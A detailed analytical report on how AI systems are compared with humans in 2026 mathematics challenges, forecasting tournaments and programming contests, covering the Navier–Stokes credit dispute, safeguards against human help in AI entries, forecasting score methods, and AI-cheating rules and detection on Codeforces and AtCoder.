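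Together, the four systems produced passing solutions to seven of the ten problems. That is a best-of-four figure, though the best single system came close, with six or seven according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*. In the third batch, whose solutions came out in October, the organisers again allowed one shot and 24 hours. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports scores of nine out of ten for ProofCouncil, an academic scaffold, and seven for GPT-6 Astra. The problems differ between batches, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but a system no longer needs human help to do well under these conditions.

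Strict conditions can limit which systems are tested. The second batch's rules excluded unreleased models, which were among the most interesting entrants in February. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) points out that a claim about mathematical ability depends on the expense, the level of human supervision and the success rate, among other things. First Proof measures these well for public systems but can't measure them for systems that companies haven't released.

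### The Navier–Stokes credit dispute

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can produce infinite speeds in a finite time. The proof resolves one of the Millennium Prize Problems. A Lean version confirms that it is correct but can't show where the ideas came from. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been working on the same problem, and there is a dispute over whether their unpublished ideas reached OpenAI's model.

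OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says the effort began on 1 September, after staff heard a rumour that two Millennium problems had been solved. They set groups of agents to work on all the open Millennium problems. They gave the Navier–Stokes groups different versions of the official problem, including those that ask for a breakdown of the equations. Other agents solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. Staff then moved more agents to Navier–Stokes, and the solution arrived on 5 September, after about 88 hours. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was released, and that the proofs differ significantly.

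Live Science reports that Buckmaster and Alpöge obtained a breakdown of the Euler equations on 15 August, using a smooth outside force on the fluid. Buckmaster considered it "a bright red flag" that OpenAI's proof also used a force, because he knew of almost nobody else taking that route. The pair had been putting their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*, Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether the model had trained on those sessions or had access to them. OpenAI told him that the model didn't look up user data, but he says he got no answer about training. He wrote that he didn't know whether OpenAI had used their data and wasn't accusing anyone.

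OpenAI's position on training changed within days. It first said it couldn't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, though it thought this unlikely. It then told the New York Times that it was "impossible" for Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months to have influenced the system. That period includes the August breakthrough but not earlier drafts, and the statement doesn't mention Alpöge's prompts.

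The public evidence favors separate discovery but doesn't settle the matter. The official problem already includes versions with an outside force, so OpenAI's agents could have worked on one of those without a leak. Their Euler result also needed no force, unlike the one Buckmaster and Alpöge had. But the account of how the agents worked comes from OpenAI. The company says it offered to show the pair all its prompts, which could reveal what staff typed but not what the model had learned in training.

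OpenAI says it had heard the rumour, so at least some outside information reached the company. The rumour contained no proof, but it gave OpenAI a reason to spend heavily on problems that had gone unsolved for decades.

OpenAI's staff intervened during the run, even if no outside idea reached the model. After seeing the Euler solution, they redirected agents and included the solution in new prompts. They also encouraged varied approaches, used Codex to pass the best insights between groups, and switched to a newer version of the model partway through. The prompts drew on the agents' own results, so the agents may well have produced all of the mathematics. The run would still have broken First Proof's one-shot rule, and it is better evidence of what OpenAI's staff and agents can do together than of what the agents can do from a single prompt.

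### What the safeguards can prove

Evaluators need some way to check that AI entries comply with rules such as First Proof's, the forecasting site Metaculus's ban on humans in the loop, and those of programming and mathematics contests. They have five main safeguards.

| Safeguard | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen code and prompts | Nobody adapted the published scaffold to the task | That the developer used this version, or ran it only once |
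| Full logs | What people and programs sent to the model in the recorded run | That there were no unrecorded runs or conversations |
| Time-stamped commitment | The answer existed by a certain time | Who or what produced it |
| Organiser-run execution | The entrants didn't steer the program or choose among runs | What happened on a model provider's servers |
| Outside observers | What people did while the observers watched | What people did beforehand or elsewhere |

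A developer can freeze code before the task is known by depositing it with the organisers or publishing its *hash*, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the file. The developer later releases the code, and anyone can check that it matches the hash. Re-running the code is a weaker check because models give different answers each time and developers update the models.

Committing to answers before a solution is published is a good way to rule out copying from it. Feng and colleagues couldn't release Aletheia's First Proof solutions in time, so they e-mailed them to the organisers 52 minutes before the deadline, and Abouzaid later confirmed their arrival. The e-mail couldn't rule out help from a mathematician. A developer could also commit to twenty answers and later reveal only the best, so the commitment should include the number of runs and the rule for choosing among them.

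Logs are the best evidence about hints, but only if they are complete. If an engineer tries a problem on Monday, notices which approach works, and puts that approach in the prompt for a fully logged run on Tuesday, Tuesday's log will include the suggestion but not the attempt it came from. An organiser can prevent this by revealing the task only when the run starts.

None of the five safeguards can establish what a model learned in training. It is easier to keep the ideas from reaching the developer. For First Proof's first batch, the organisers tested questions on commercial models with data sharing switched off, knowing that Google would still keep the conversations for 3 days and OpenAI for 30. For the second batch, they asked contributors not to discuss the problems with any AI system unless its provider stored nothing. They left ChatGPT 5.5 Pro out of the preliminary tests because it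 didn't offer zero data retention.

Organisers should run public models themselves by default, because this gives the strongest assurance that nobody helps the model during a run. Developers are less likely to hand over an unreleased model, so the best available combination for those is probably a secret task, code frozen in advance, complete logs, and observers who choose when the run starts and receive every output directly. The observers would still depend on the company to show them every channel through which its staff could reach the model.

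## Forecasting tournaments

First Proof's organisers could start each system themselves and collect its answers within a day. Forecasting tournaments last for months, and the bots usually run on their owners' computers. Human forecasters can consult chatbots, owners can correct their bots, and bots can look up what people have already predicted.

The forecasting website Metaculus recruits people each season to answer the same questions as AI bots, while ForecastBench still compares new AI systems with forecasts that superforecasters made in July 2024.

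### How the scores work

ForecastBench uses the *Brier score*, the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25. Since March 2026 the leaderboard has shown a *Brier Index*, 100 × (1 − √Brier score), on which higher is better and always answering 50% gives 50.

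Metaculus compares a team of bots with a team of people. On a yes-or-no question, the bots' *head-to-head score* is:

100 × ln(probability the bots gave to what happened / probability the people gave to it)

Suppose the bots gave an event a 60% chance and the people gave it 75%. If it happens, the bots score 100 × ln(0.60/0.75), or about −22. If it doesn't, they score 100 × ln(0.40/0.25), or about +47. A score of zero means a tie. Confident mistakes lose many points on this scale. For example, a forecast of 1% for something that happens scores 391 points worse than a forecast of 50%.

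### How Metaculus keeps people out of the bots' forecasts

Metaculus set rules for its first bot tournament in July 2024 under the heading "No human in the loop". Owners could not let their own forecasts influence their bots' forecasts. They could improve their bots during the season and test them on closed questions, but they could not preview a bot's answer to an open or upcoming question and then adjust the bot. Bots had to submit forecasts by program, with no manual entry. A forecast counted only if the bot also posted its reasoning, which Metaculus published once the question closed. Prize winners had to hand over their code or a description of how the bot worked. By spring 2026, according to Metaculus' *AI Forecasting Benchmark Series* page, bot makers also had to let Metaculus inspect their code.

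The timing of the questions makes cheating harder. In 2024 each question stayed open for 24 hours, which gave owners plenty of time to review a bot's answer. In spring 2026 Metaculus opened a question every two hours, day and night, and closed it after an hour and a half, so an owner would have had to stay up all night to check every forecast.

A bot's owner could still step in during the day. Changing one forecast from 1% to 50% on a question that resolves yes gains 391 points, or about 4 points per question over a season of 99 questions. Metaculus's main comparison is fairly robust to this because it combines ten bots into a team. On yes-or-no questions, the team's forecast is the median of the ten bots' forecasts, which one altered answer barely moves.

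Metaculus chooses the ten best bots by ranking them on questions that the human team doesn't answer, then compares those ten with the humans on questions that both answer. Ranking the bots on the shared questions would favour those that had been lucky on them.

The human team consists of ten "Pros", whom Metaculus selects for their forecasting record and clear explanations. Their forecasts stay private during the tournament, so the bots can't copy them. But the 2024 rules allow bots to use any public forecast, including those on prediction markets and Metaculus itself. The bots' scores therefore measure how well they forecast with access to other people's predictions.

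Pros and bots also work under different conditions. Pros have three days for each question and can discuss it with one another, while bots answer in the last 90 minutes, when they can use the latest news. Bots can also submit more finely shaped probability distributions than a person can enter by clicking on a screen. Some bot makers exploited this by putting all of a bot's probability on whole numbers, which raised its score without making it a better forecaster. When Metaculus finds questions where this works, it now converts them to a format that removes the advantage.

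### The gap since 2024

Wilson reported the spring season for Metaculus in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (2026) and the summer results in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026), published on 1 December.

| Season | Bot team's average score against the Pros | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
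| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | About −6.6 to 6.1 (calculated here from the p-value of 0.935) |

If the Pros gave 70% to the actual outcome of a yes-or-no question, a score of −20.03 means the bots gave it about 57%, and a score of −1.25 means they gave it about 69%.

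The spring and summer results don't show that the two sides are equal. The spring interval is compatible with a Pro lead of almost 5 points or a bot lead of more than 2. If the true gap were 1.25 points and scores varied from question to question as much as they did in spring, Metaculus would need about 1,650 shared questions for an 80% chance of detecting it, which is nearly 17 seasons at 99 questions each.

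The drop from 20 points to about 1 is much too large to be noise, but something other than better bots could have caused it. Easy questions would also shrink the gap, because both teams would be close to certain and have little room to disagree. The spring interval is less than half as wide as the one for the second quarter of 2025, on a similar number of questions, which is consistent with either easier questions or bots that had become more like the Pros. The summer result makes easy questions a less likely explanation, since the scores varied more again and the gap stayed close to zero.

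The claim that bots match Pros applies to the combined forecasts of the best bots. In spring, nine of the ten Pros individually outscored every bot, though only four did in summer. Combining forecasts seems to help the bots. In spring, the top bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pro team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2 in the same analysis. Adding weak bots lowers the score, and a team of all 274 bots in the summer tournament scored −12.08.

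### What the Pros' use of AI would change

Metaculus's published method for the spring season covers how it chose the Pros, how long they had and what they could see of each other's work. It gives no rule on AI use or figures for how much AI the Pros used. Pros use language models, as other forecasters do, so they are not an AI-free baseline. They come closest to the "ordinary present-day tools" condition described earlier, but there is no record of which tools they used. Using AI breaks no published rule of the tournament, so it isn't contamination there, but it becomes a problem when someone cites the result as a contest between bots and unaided people.

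In spring, the bots' score against the Pros was −1.25 points per question. If AI raised the Pros' scores by more than 1.25 points per question, the bots would have been ahead of unaided Pros. That is a small amount of help, equivalent to moving the Pros' forecast for something that happened from 70% to 70.9%. If AI added more than 4.87 points, equivalent to moving the forecast from 70% to about 73.5%, the whole 95% interval would favour the bots.

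If Pros used more AI in 2026 than in 2024 and it made them more accurate, however, their lead over the bots should have grown. The bots would then have gained even more on unaided people than the table suggests. The Pros' use of AI could explain the narrower gap only if it made them less accurate, for example if they replaced good judgements of their own with a model's mediocre ones.

The most relevant experiment on how large *g* could be is by Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*. In November 2023 they recruited 1,152 people on Prolific to forecast six quantities, such as the number of commercial flights in operation on New Year's Eve and the dollar's value in roubles. They randomly assigned each person one of three chatbots. The first was GPT-4 Turbo with instructions to reason like a superforecaster. The second was the same model with instructions to be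 overconfident and ignore base rates. The third, used as the control, was an older, weaker model that was told not to give forecasts.

Average error on a standardised scale was 0.89 in the control group, 0.68 in the group using the superforecasting assistant (24% lower) and 0.64 in the group using the deliberately biased assistant (28% lower). The difference between the two GPT-4 groups was not significant. One question, about the computing power of the Bitcoin network, strongly affected the results. Without it, the superforecasting assistant reduced error by 41% and the biased one by 29%.

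The 24% improvement probably overstates what Pros would gain, since a Pro would look up a figure such as the number of flights. The participants were members of the public who could type in any number, and some of their guesses were wildly wrong. Almost any informed estimate helps someone who has no idea how many flights there are, which may be why even the biased assistant helped.

Other features of the experiment point the other way. GPT-4 Turbo had no internet access and was far weaker than today's models. The control group also had a chatbot, so the experiment compared strong AI with weak AI rather than no AI, and control participants could have opened ChatGPT in another tab. Schoenegger and colleagues also excluded 161 people who failed an attention check or didn't use their assigned assistant, so the analysis wasn't strictly intention-to-treat.

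The experiment is good evidence that AI can change forecasts by enough to matter, but it can't give a value of *g* for Pros in 2026, because errors in flight numbers don't convert into head-to-head points. The measured gap is now so small that even a small fraction of the experiment's gain could determine which side is ahead.

### How ForecastBench separates the sides

In the original design of *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024), AI teams received 1,000 questions every two weeks and had 24 hours to answer them. The organisers set that many questions partly to make answering by hand impractical. Half the questions paired two events and asked for the probability of each of the four combinations of outcomes at up to eight future dates, so a single question could require 32 forecasts.

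The benchmark now has 500 questions per round. Half are *market questions*, taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and half are *dataset questions*, which a program generates from sources such as economic statistics and Wikipedia. Each dataset question can require forecasts for up to eight dates, so a round can require 2,250 forecasts, which is still far too many for a person to make carefully in a day.

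Even with a large question set, a person could still skim a bot's answers for blunders. Suppose someone changes two of the 250 market forecasts from 1% to 50%, and both events happen. The average Brier score on that round's market questions improves by about 0.006. There is no evidence that any team has done this, but that improvement is larger than the gap between the best AI entry and the superforecasters on market questions.

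For the human baseline, Karger and colleagues recruited 39 superforecasters in July 2024 and guaranteed them $1,000 each, plus bonuses for accuracy. Each answered 20 questions drawn at random from a set of 200. About halfway through the nine-day period, they could see one another's forecasts, discuss them and answer more questions. The benchmark uses the median forecast for each question, based on eight people's answers on average.

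The organisers also surveyed 500 members of the public, recruited through Prolific and Facebook advertisements. These participants received $10 for an hour-long survey and no accuracy bonus for that part.

The participant instructions that Karger and colleagues reproduce contain no rule about AI. The superforecasters did supply their search terms and the web pages they found useful, but this record depends on what they chose to report. Covert AI use was a greater risk in the public survey because participants worked unsupervised for a flat fee. The survey still supports the conclusion that the public ranked behind several language models. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in October 2025 that the median public forecast had fallen from 2nd to 22nd on the leaderboard. If AI had helped the public participants, their unaided forecasts would have ranked even lower.

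ForecastBench separates human and AI forecasts least well on market questions, because both tournament entries and human participants received a recent market forecast, or price. Dominus quotes a superforecaster who called a price of 36% "about right". In the first results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored better with the market prices (an overall Brier score of 0.122) than without them (0.136), compared with 0.096 for the superforecasters.

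GPT-4.5 relied heavily on these prices. Besides the 0.994 correlation reported earlier, its forecasts matched the market price exactly on 26 of 122 questions and differed from it by a median of half a percentage point. Copying wasn't its best strategy, because the prices were usually ten days old when forecasts were due. A bot with a search tool can fetch the current price, and copying that price is harder to detect because the organisers never supplied it.

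Giving models market prices can also hide progress. The institute estimated that the best models' Brier scores on market questions were improving by 0.036 a year on the baseline leaderboard, where models get neither prices nor tools, but by only 0.015 a year on the tournament leaderboard. A weak model that copies the market already does well, so a stronger successor has little room to improve. The institute told Dominus that it plans to retire the baseline leaderboard. Retiring it would make it harder to know how well models forecast without help from a crowd.

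### The parity claim and Good Judgment's objections

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several AI entries were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best came from Cassi AI, whose system breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for news and combines forecasts from several models. Cassi's entry had a p-value of 0.41 in a test of whether it was as accurate as the superforecasters, and the leading entries from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values between 0.14 and 0.16. Cassi's was also the first named system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

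High p-values mean the data don't rule out equal accuracy, but they don't show that accuracy is equal. The institute was careful to describe the results only as more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead.

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, replied about a week later with *Not So Fast*. It mainly objected that AI systems keep improving while the human score dates from a single exercise in 2024. It also objected that the superforecasters had worked "largely alone, with minimal updating", whereas they normally discuss questions and revise their forecasts as news arrives. Karger and colleagues describe a group stage, so the claim about working alone is overstated, but the objection about updating is fair because nine days in July leave little time to revise a forecast about December.

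Good Judgment also argued that many market questions don't require much judgement. The institute had given two examples: whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. A system with good access to sports and climate data could do well on both without understanding politics. This limits what the parity claim covers but isn't a reason to doubt the scores.

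Its third objection was that nobody had checked whether the leading systems were forecasting independently or adjusting market prices. It cited a Financial Times test in which an AI system forecast the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions about as well as the market did, but the system's explanations referred to market-based trackers. The warning is fair, but the test covered only one system and one type of question, for which good market prices are easy to find.

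Good Judgment praised Metaculus for keeping its human benchmark fresh and noted that the Pros had led every season "by a large margin". That was true of the results published as of July. The spring and summer results have since come out, and they put the Pros and the AI entries close together. Because this comparison uses a fresh human baseline, it is the best reason to think that ForecastBench's parity claim isn't merely a product of its old one.

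Another objection comes from a superforecaster quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, who warned in response to one of the institute's surveys that "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance". This resembles the earlier example of 100 teams trying an open problem, although the risk is smaller when systems answer the same questions, because they tend to be lucky or unlucky together. Metaculus largely avoids the problem by using separate questions to choose its bot team, while attention on ForecastBench naturally goes to the top entry.

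### Comparing forecasters with a price-copier

In a pseudonymous analysis published in August 2026, Dominus addresses the copying objection by calculating the score a forecaster would get by submitting the market price unchanged. On market questions, ForecastBench adjusts for difficulty by subtracting the Brier score of the market price on the day forecasts were due. Copying that day's price would therefore score zero, and a negative score means the forecaster did better than the market.

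To turn this into a Brier Index, the benchmark adds back the market's average Brier score, which was 0.0769 in August. Copying the due-date price scores 100 × (1 − √0.0769), or 72.3. Entrants saw a price that was ten days older and slightly less accurate, so copying it gives the score of 70.9 mentioned earlier.

| Forecaster | Brier score minus the market's | Brier Index, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
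| Copier of the price shown | +0.0076 | 70.9 |
| Copier of the price on the due date | 0 | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | −0.0173 | 75.6 |
| Cassi's best entry | −0.0220 | 76.6 |

Dominus tested 527 entries and found that 442 were significantly less accurate than the market price. None was significantly more accurate after a correction for the number of tests. Without the correction, Cassi's entry (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017) were significantly more accurate than the market.

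Dominus defends the uncorrected tests by saying that other people had singled out these two forecasters beforehand. This is a good defense for the superforecasters, whose forecasts were the benchmark's expert baseline from the start. It is less convincing for Cassi, which the institute singled out because it topped a leaderboard based on much of the same data, so Cassi's p-value probably overstates the evidence.

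The analysis still weakens the copying objection, because a system that only copied market prices, even current ones, would score about 72, and Cassi's entry scored more than four points higher. The entry may well start from the market price, as the superforecasters could, and it is still unknown whether it could forecast as well on a question that no market covers.

Dominus lists several limits. A forecast close to the market price doesn't prove that the system copied the price, because two good forecasters will often agree. External teams don't publish what they put in their prompts, and only the benchmark's own models have been run both with and without prices. The copier's score also changes as new questions resolve, so it has to be recalculated for each date.

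The same calculation explains why the superforecasters' score fell between April and August although their forecasts hadn't changed. In April, according to Good Judgment, they had a Brier Index of 80.3 on market questions, and the nearest AI entry had 75.8. By August the superforecasters' score was 75.6, because the market questions in the pool had become harder and the average that the benchmark adds back had risen by 37%. Comparing Cassi's August score of 76.6 with the superforecasters' April score of 80.3 would lead to the wrong conclusion that people were still well ahead.

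### Frozen and fresh baselines

A frozen human baseline is especially hard to reuse in forecasting. METR can give a new model the same software tasks that people completed years ago, but ForecastBench can't give it the questions from July 2024, because many of the outcomes are now known and the model may have read about them. Superforecasters and current systems have therefore answered different questions, and the comparison depends on the difficulty adjustment. Half of the superforecasters' score also comes from market questions, of which only 57 had resolved by August 2026, compared with up to 3,076 for AI entries.

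One advantage of the 2024 baseline is that AI probably contributed little to it. The best models of the time were much less accurate than superforecasters, who would have gained little by deferring to them. In an extreme case, every superforecaster would have used AI, and it would have cut their Brier score by 24%, the reduction in error that Schoenegger and colleagues found among the public. The superforecasters' score of 0.081 in the October 2025 ranking would then correspond to about 0.107 without AI, slightly worse than GPT-4.5's 0.101. If AI had cut their score by only 6%, for example because a quarter of them used it, their score without AI would be about 0.086, still clearly better than GPT-4.5's. The second case is much more plausible for 2024, though a few AI users wouldn't affect a median forecast exactly as they would an average.

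A fresh human baseline needs no adjustment for difficulty, because the humans and the AI answer the same questions at about the same time. But participants in 2026 have access to AI that forecasts about as well as they do, and consulting it could improve their forecasts considerably. As AI gets better, it becomes more important to know which AI tools, if any, the human forecasters used.

Open contests provide fresh human opponents but barely separate human and AI entries. De Neufville, who works with one of the competing AI companies, reported in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that AI agents held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup in August 2026, including first. Human entrants use their own computers and may consult whatever they like, so a winning bot has beaten people who had an unknown amount of AI help. The win is more impressive if that help was useful, but it can't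 show how the bot compares with people working without AI.

In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) cites ForecastBench and the Metaculus Cup as evidence that AI forecasters "now equal or beat top human performance" on traditional questions. The claim that the best systems equal top humans is well supported, since two benchmarks with different weaknesses both support it. The evidence that they beat top humans is weaker. The Pros were still slightly ahead in both of Metaculus's 2026 comparisons, and Cassi's lead over the superforecasters is well within the margin of error.

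Metaculus's fresh comparison is the better guide to whether AI can now replace a good forecaster with modern tools. The 2024 superforecasters are still useful for judging whether AI has passed what people could do largely on their own, because it would be hard to recruit a similar group today and be sure that they worked without AI.

As of early December, the Forecasting Research Institute does not appear to have published the superforecaster round it planned for autumn 2026, or said whether participants may use AI. If it repeats the 2024 instructions and the superforecasters' accuracy improves, readers won't be able to tell how much of the improvement came from chatbots. The institute could find out by randomly assigning some superforecasters to work with AI and others without it, on the same questions as the bots. At the 2024 rate, a second group of 39 would cost $39,000 plus bonuses.

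## Programming and mathematics contests

Contests avoid most of the difficulties of evaluating forecasts, because a round lasts hours instead of months, every problem has a checkable answer, and there is no market price to copy. It remains uncertain whether human contestants used AI and whether people helped produce the AI entries.

*Competitive programming* means writing short programs against the clock. An automatic judge runs each submission on hidden tests, reports whether it passed, and updates a public scoreboard. In *FAIR*, Pan, Gao and colleagues (2025) interviewed 37 contestants, coaches, problem setters and moderators about AI in these contests, surveyed 207 contestants, and collected the records of 336 online rounds. They contrast two settings. Organisers of the big on-site finals search contestants at the door and seat them at computers with no internet access. These finals include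 the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), for university teams, and the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), for school students. In online rounds, on sites such as Codeforces and AtCoder, thousands of people compete from home on their own computers.

An on-site final is therefore close to an ideal no-AI human baseline, but it covers only a few hundred exceptional people. Anyone who wants to compare a model with ordinary contestants has to use the online rounds.

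### What Codeforces and AtCoder allow

Codeforces founder Mike Mirzayanov announced the site's AI rule in September 2024. Contestants may not give an AI system any part of a problem to get a solution, or ask it why a submission failed. The rule also applies to people who enter out of competition, so nobody can legitimately run an AI in a rated round by entering unofficially.

AtCoder, a Japanese contest site, has two sets of rules on generative AI. AtCoder (2025) sets out the stricter set, for algorithm contests, where each problem has a correct answer. AtCoder's *Generative AI Rule Changes for Short AHCs* (2026) covers short *heuristic* contests, where entrants find the best solution they can to a problem too big to solve perfectly.

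| | Codeforces | AtCoder algorithm contests | AtCoder short heuristic contests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of the rule | September 2024 | October 2025 | August 2026 |
| Translating the problem with AI | Yes, without summary or interpretation | Yes, chatbots only with AtCoder's prompt | Yes, with AtCoder's prompt |
| AI code completion | Only for syntax and minor suggestions | No | Yes, in three named products |
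| Routine code from a chatbot | Yes | No, but entrants may bring AI-written code prepared beforehand | No |
| Finding bugs with a chatbot | No | No | No |

Codeforces' rule on code completion is hard to follow because the same tool offers both permitted and forbidden help. AtCoder bans completion in algorithm contests because a comment typed into the code can work as a prompt. AtCoder lets contestants search the web but tells them to avoid AI search modes. If a search engine puts an AI summary above the results, it tells contestants to "take care not to view such content", which will sometimes be impossible.

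AtCoder extended its AI ban to harder contests as models improved. In June 2024, *Regarding Rule Changes in ABC Due to the Rise of Generative AI* restricted AI only in the beginner series, where AtCoder foresaw a "collapse of competitiveness". *Generative AI Rule Changes Regarding ARC Div. 1* later extended the ban to the upper division of the middle series, because AI could by then solve many of its easier problems. AtCoder added the hardest series in October 2025. These dates matter to anyone reusing old standings as a frozen baseline, because some contestants in a top-level round from early 2025 may have used AI with permission, though it would have helped them less than it would now.

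Heuristic contests kept looser AI rules for longer. AtCoder's June 2025 rules (AtCoder, 2025) banned scripts that had AI improve a solution repeatedly, but let entrants ask a chatbot for ideas, code and bug fixes. AtCoder stopped allowing this in short contests on 29 August 2026, saying that AI could now do most of the job from the problem statement alone and that people who paid for better models had an advantage. For long contests, it plans a human-only division and a division with AI. If both divisions get the same problem, evaluators will have two human baselines for it, one with AI and one without. The gap between them won't cleanly measure uplift, since people will choose which division to enter.

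Security contests face the same pressure. In a *capture-the-flag* contest, teams break into deliberately weak systems to find hidden strings of text, traditionally with any tool they like. LakeCTF's *The no-LLM policy* now forbids all language models, including autocomplete, on the grounds that the winning strategy had become to "optimize your agentic workflow".

### How much cheating gets through

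Codeforces' announcement names one kind of evidence against a contestant: code that matches someone else's and wasn't on the internet before the round. This catches contestants who share a solution but misses those whose chatbots wrote different programs, and a chatbot will rewrite a program on request. When a user pointed this out, an organiser replied that "in the context of online competitions, we cannot enforce all the rules strictly".

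By about March 2026 the site was also banning people on circumstantial evidence. Vladosiya, a staff member, explained in one case that moderators can't see anyone's conversations with AI tools, so they look for several red flags in the submissions. In this case they included pointless renaming of variables, inconsistent spacing, and a problem solved in four and a half minutes, a speed that only a few of the site's best contestants had approached. This is a defensible way to run a website with many cheats and few moderators, but it is less suitable for a human baseline, because treating unusual speed or high scores as evidence of cheating will remove some of the best honest contestants.

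Codeforces still removes few contestants. By Pan and colleagues' count, moderators removed 2–3% of entrants from the standings in the two lowest divisions, 1.8% in Division 2 and only 0.18% in Division 1, where the strongest contestants compete. These figures cover all cheating, not just AI use. The rate didn't rise sharply after the site announced its AI rule, and it fell slightly in Divisions 2 and 3.

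Other signs changed a good deal. Contestants wrote more of their accepted programs in Python, and in several divisions many more of them solved problems at almost perfectly regular intervals, as if a script were submitting the solutions. Pan and colleagues caution that this proves nothing about any individual, and people may have taken up Python for other reasons. Still, if most covert AI use went unnoticed, one would expect the removal rate to stay flat while these anomalies grew. One contestant who coordinates beginner rounds had seen users rely on AI across thirty contests without a single automatic flag.

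Moderators on another site told Pan and colleagues that they almost never punish innocent contestants, citing only a handful of reversals among thousands of sanctions. This is weak evidence, because wrongly accused contestants who can't prove their innocence are still counted as cheats. In a more convincing sting, moderators leaked solutions with a deliberate flaw, and hundreds of submissions failed together on an obscure test that exposed it. But a sting catches only contestants who get solutions from a shared source, so it would miss someone working alone with a chatbot.

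In the survey, 89% of contestants agreed that using AI in an official contest is cheating, and about 61% trusted organisers to enforce the rules fairly. Pan and colleagues suggest checking people's online results against their performance on site. For an evaluator, this is the most attractive of their proposals because it doesn't depend on a detector, but most online contestants never reach an on-site final.

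### How a model gets a rating

Developers like to report a contest *rating*, a number that predicts who will finish above whom. Codeforces uses a version of the Elo system from chess and treats finishing above someone as beating them. The expected score of a contestant rated *R* against an opponent rated *S* is:

expected score = 1/(1 + 10^((*S* − *R*)/400))

This gives 0.50 against someone with the same rating and about 0.09 against someone rated 400 points higher. After each round, the site raises the ratings of people who did better than expected and lowers the ratings of people who did worse.

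Most models have never had a contest account, so their developers run them on problems from past rounds, insert the score into the recorded standings, and calculate the rating that matches the resulting place. The Decoder reported in 2024 that OpenAI's o1 got its rating of 1807 from simulated contests of this sort. With or without an account, a model's rating depends on the people in the standings.

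Suppose a model's true strength is 1500, and so is the rating of every opponent it meets. If all of them work alone, it scores 0.50. Now let 10% of them covertly use AI and perform 400 points above their rating:

expected score = 0.9 × 0.50 + 0.1 × 0.09 = 0.459

A rating system that treats the opponents as ordinary 1500-rated entrants will assign the model the rating that corresponds to a score of 0.459 against them. The difference from 1500 is 400 × log₁₀(0.459/0.541), or about 28 points down, so the model's rating settles near 1472 although the model has not changed.

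The number of covert users affects the model's rating more than the size of their advantage does. If they made up 10% of opponents and were unbeatable, the model would score 0.45 and its rating would be 35 points too low. If they instead made up 20% of opponents and kept their 400-point advantage, its rating would be 57 points too low.

All this assumes that the opponents earned their ratings unaided and began cheating only when they met the model. The rating of someone who has always cheated already reflects the help. Suppose everyone's unaided strength is 1500, a tenth of the pool has long played 400 points stronger by cheating, and the site keeps the average at 1500. The cheaters then settle around 1860 and the honest contestants around 1460. A model as good as the honest contestants also gets about 1460. It ranks correctly beside them but looks 40 points weaker than an equally good model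 rated before the cheating began. Long-standing cheating therefore mostly distorts comparisons between years.

Only undetected cheats do this damage, since moderators remove the others from the standings. If moderators catch half of the cheats in Division 2, another 1.8% or so of the field is cheating undetected, and a model's rating is about 5 points too low under the first example's assumptions. If they catch one in ten, about a sixth of the remaining field is cheating and the error is about 47 points. That is still less than half the width of International Master (2300 to 2399), the narrowest Codeforces tier above the beginners' tier. Covert AI use therefore explains little of the gap when a model is rated hundreds of points below the top humans, but it matters far more for claims about first place.

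Developers who simulate contests also have to choose between older and recent rounds, and both have drawbacks. The human standings in rounds from before 2022 are free of chatbot use, but a model may have seen the solutions in training. Pan and colleagues cite a finding that GPT-4 did significantly worse on Codeforces problems released after 2022. A model won't have seen the solutions to a round from last week, but some of the people in the standings will have used AI. Developers can also inflate a simulated rating by giving the model more attempts than a contestant would risk, since contestants lose points for wrong submissions.

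### AI entries at the programming finals

The AtCoder World Tour Finals invite about a dozen of the best contestants to Tokyo. In July 2025 they spent ten hours on a single heuristic problem, with an OpenAI model competing in an exhibition match. AtCoder (2025) announced OpenAI as both a sponsor and an entrant. The model ran autonomously under the same rules as the human contestants, according to The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals*. According to heise online's *AI loses in coding duel* (2025), everyone worked on identical hardware from AtCoder. That presumably means the machines that ran the entrants' programs, because a large model runs in a data centre, which the human finalists did not have. The model came second to Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer known as Psyho.

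A year later, OpenAI's system won easily. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that the system won the heuristic final even though the organisers had picked a problem meant to favour people. Psyho guessed that humans would need at least a few more days of work to match its result. In the algorithm final, which OpenAI's models hadn't been good enough to enter in 2025, the system solved all five problems, including two that none of the twelve human finalists solved.

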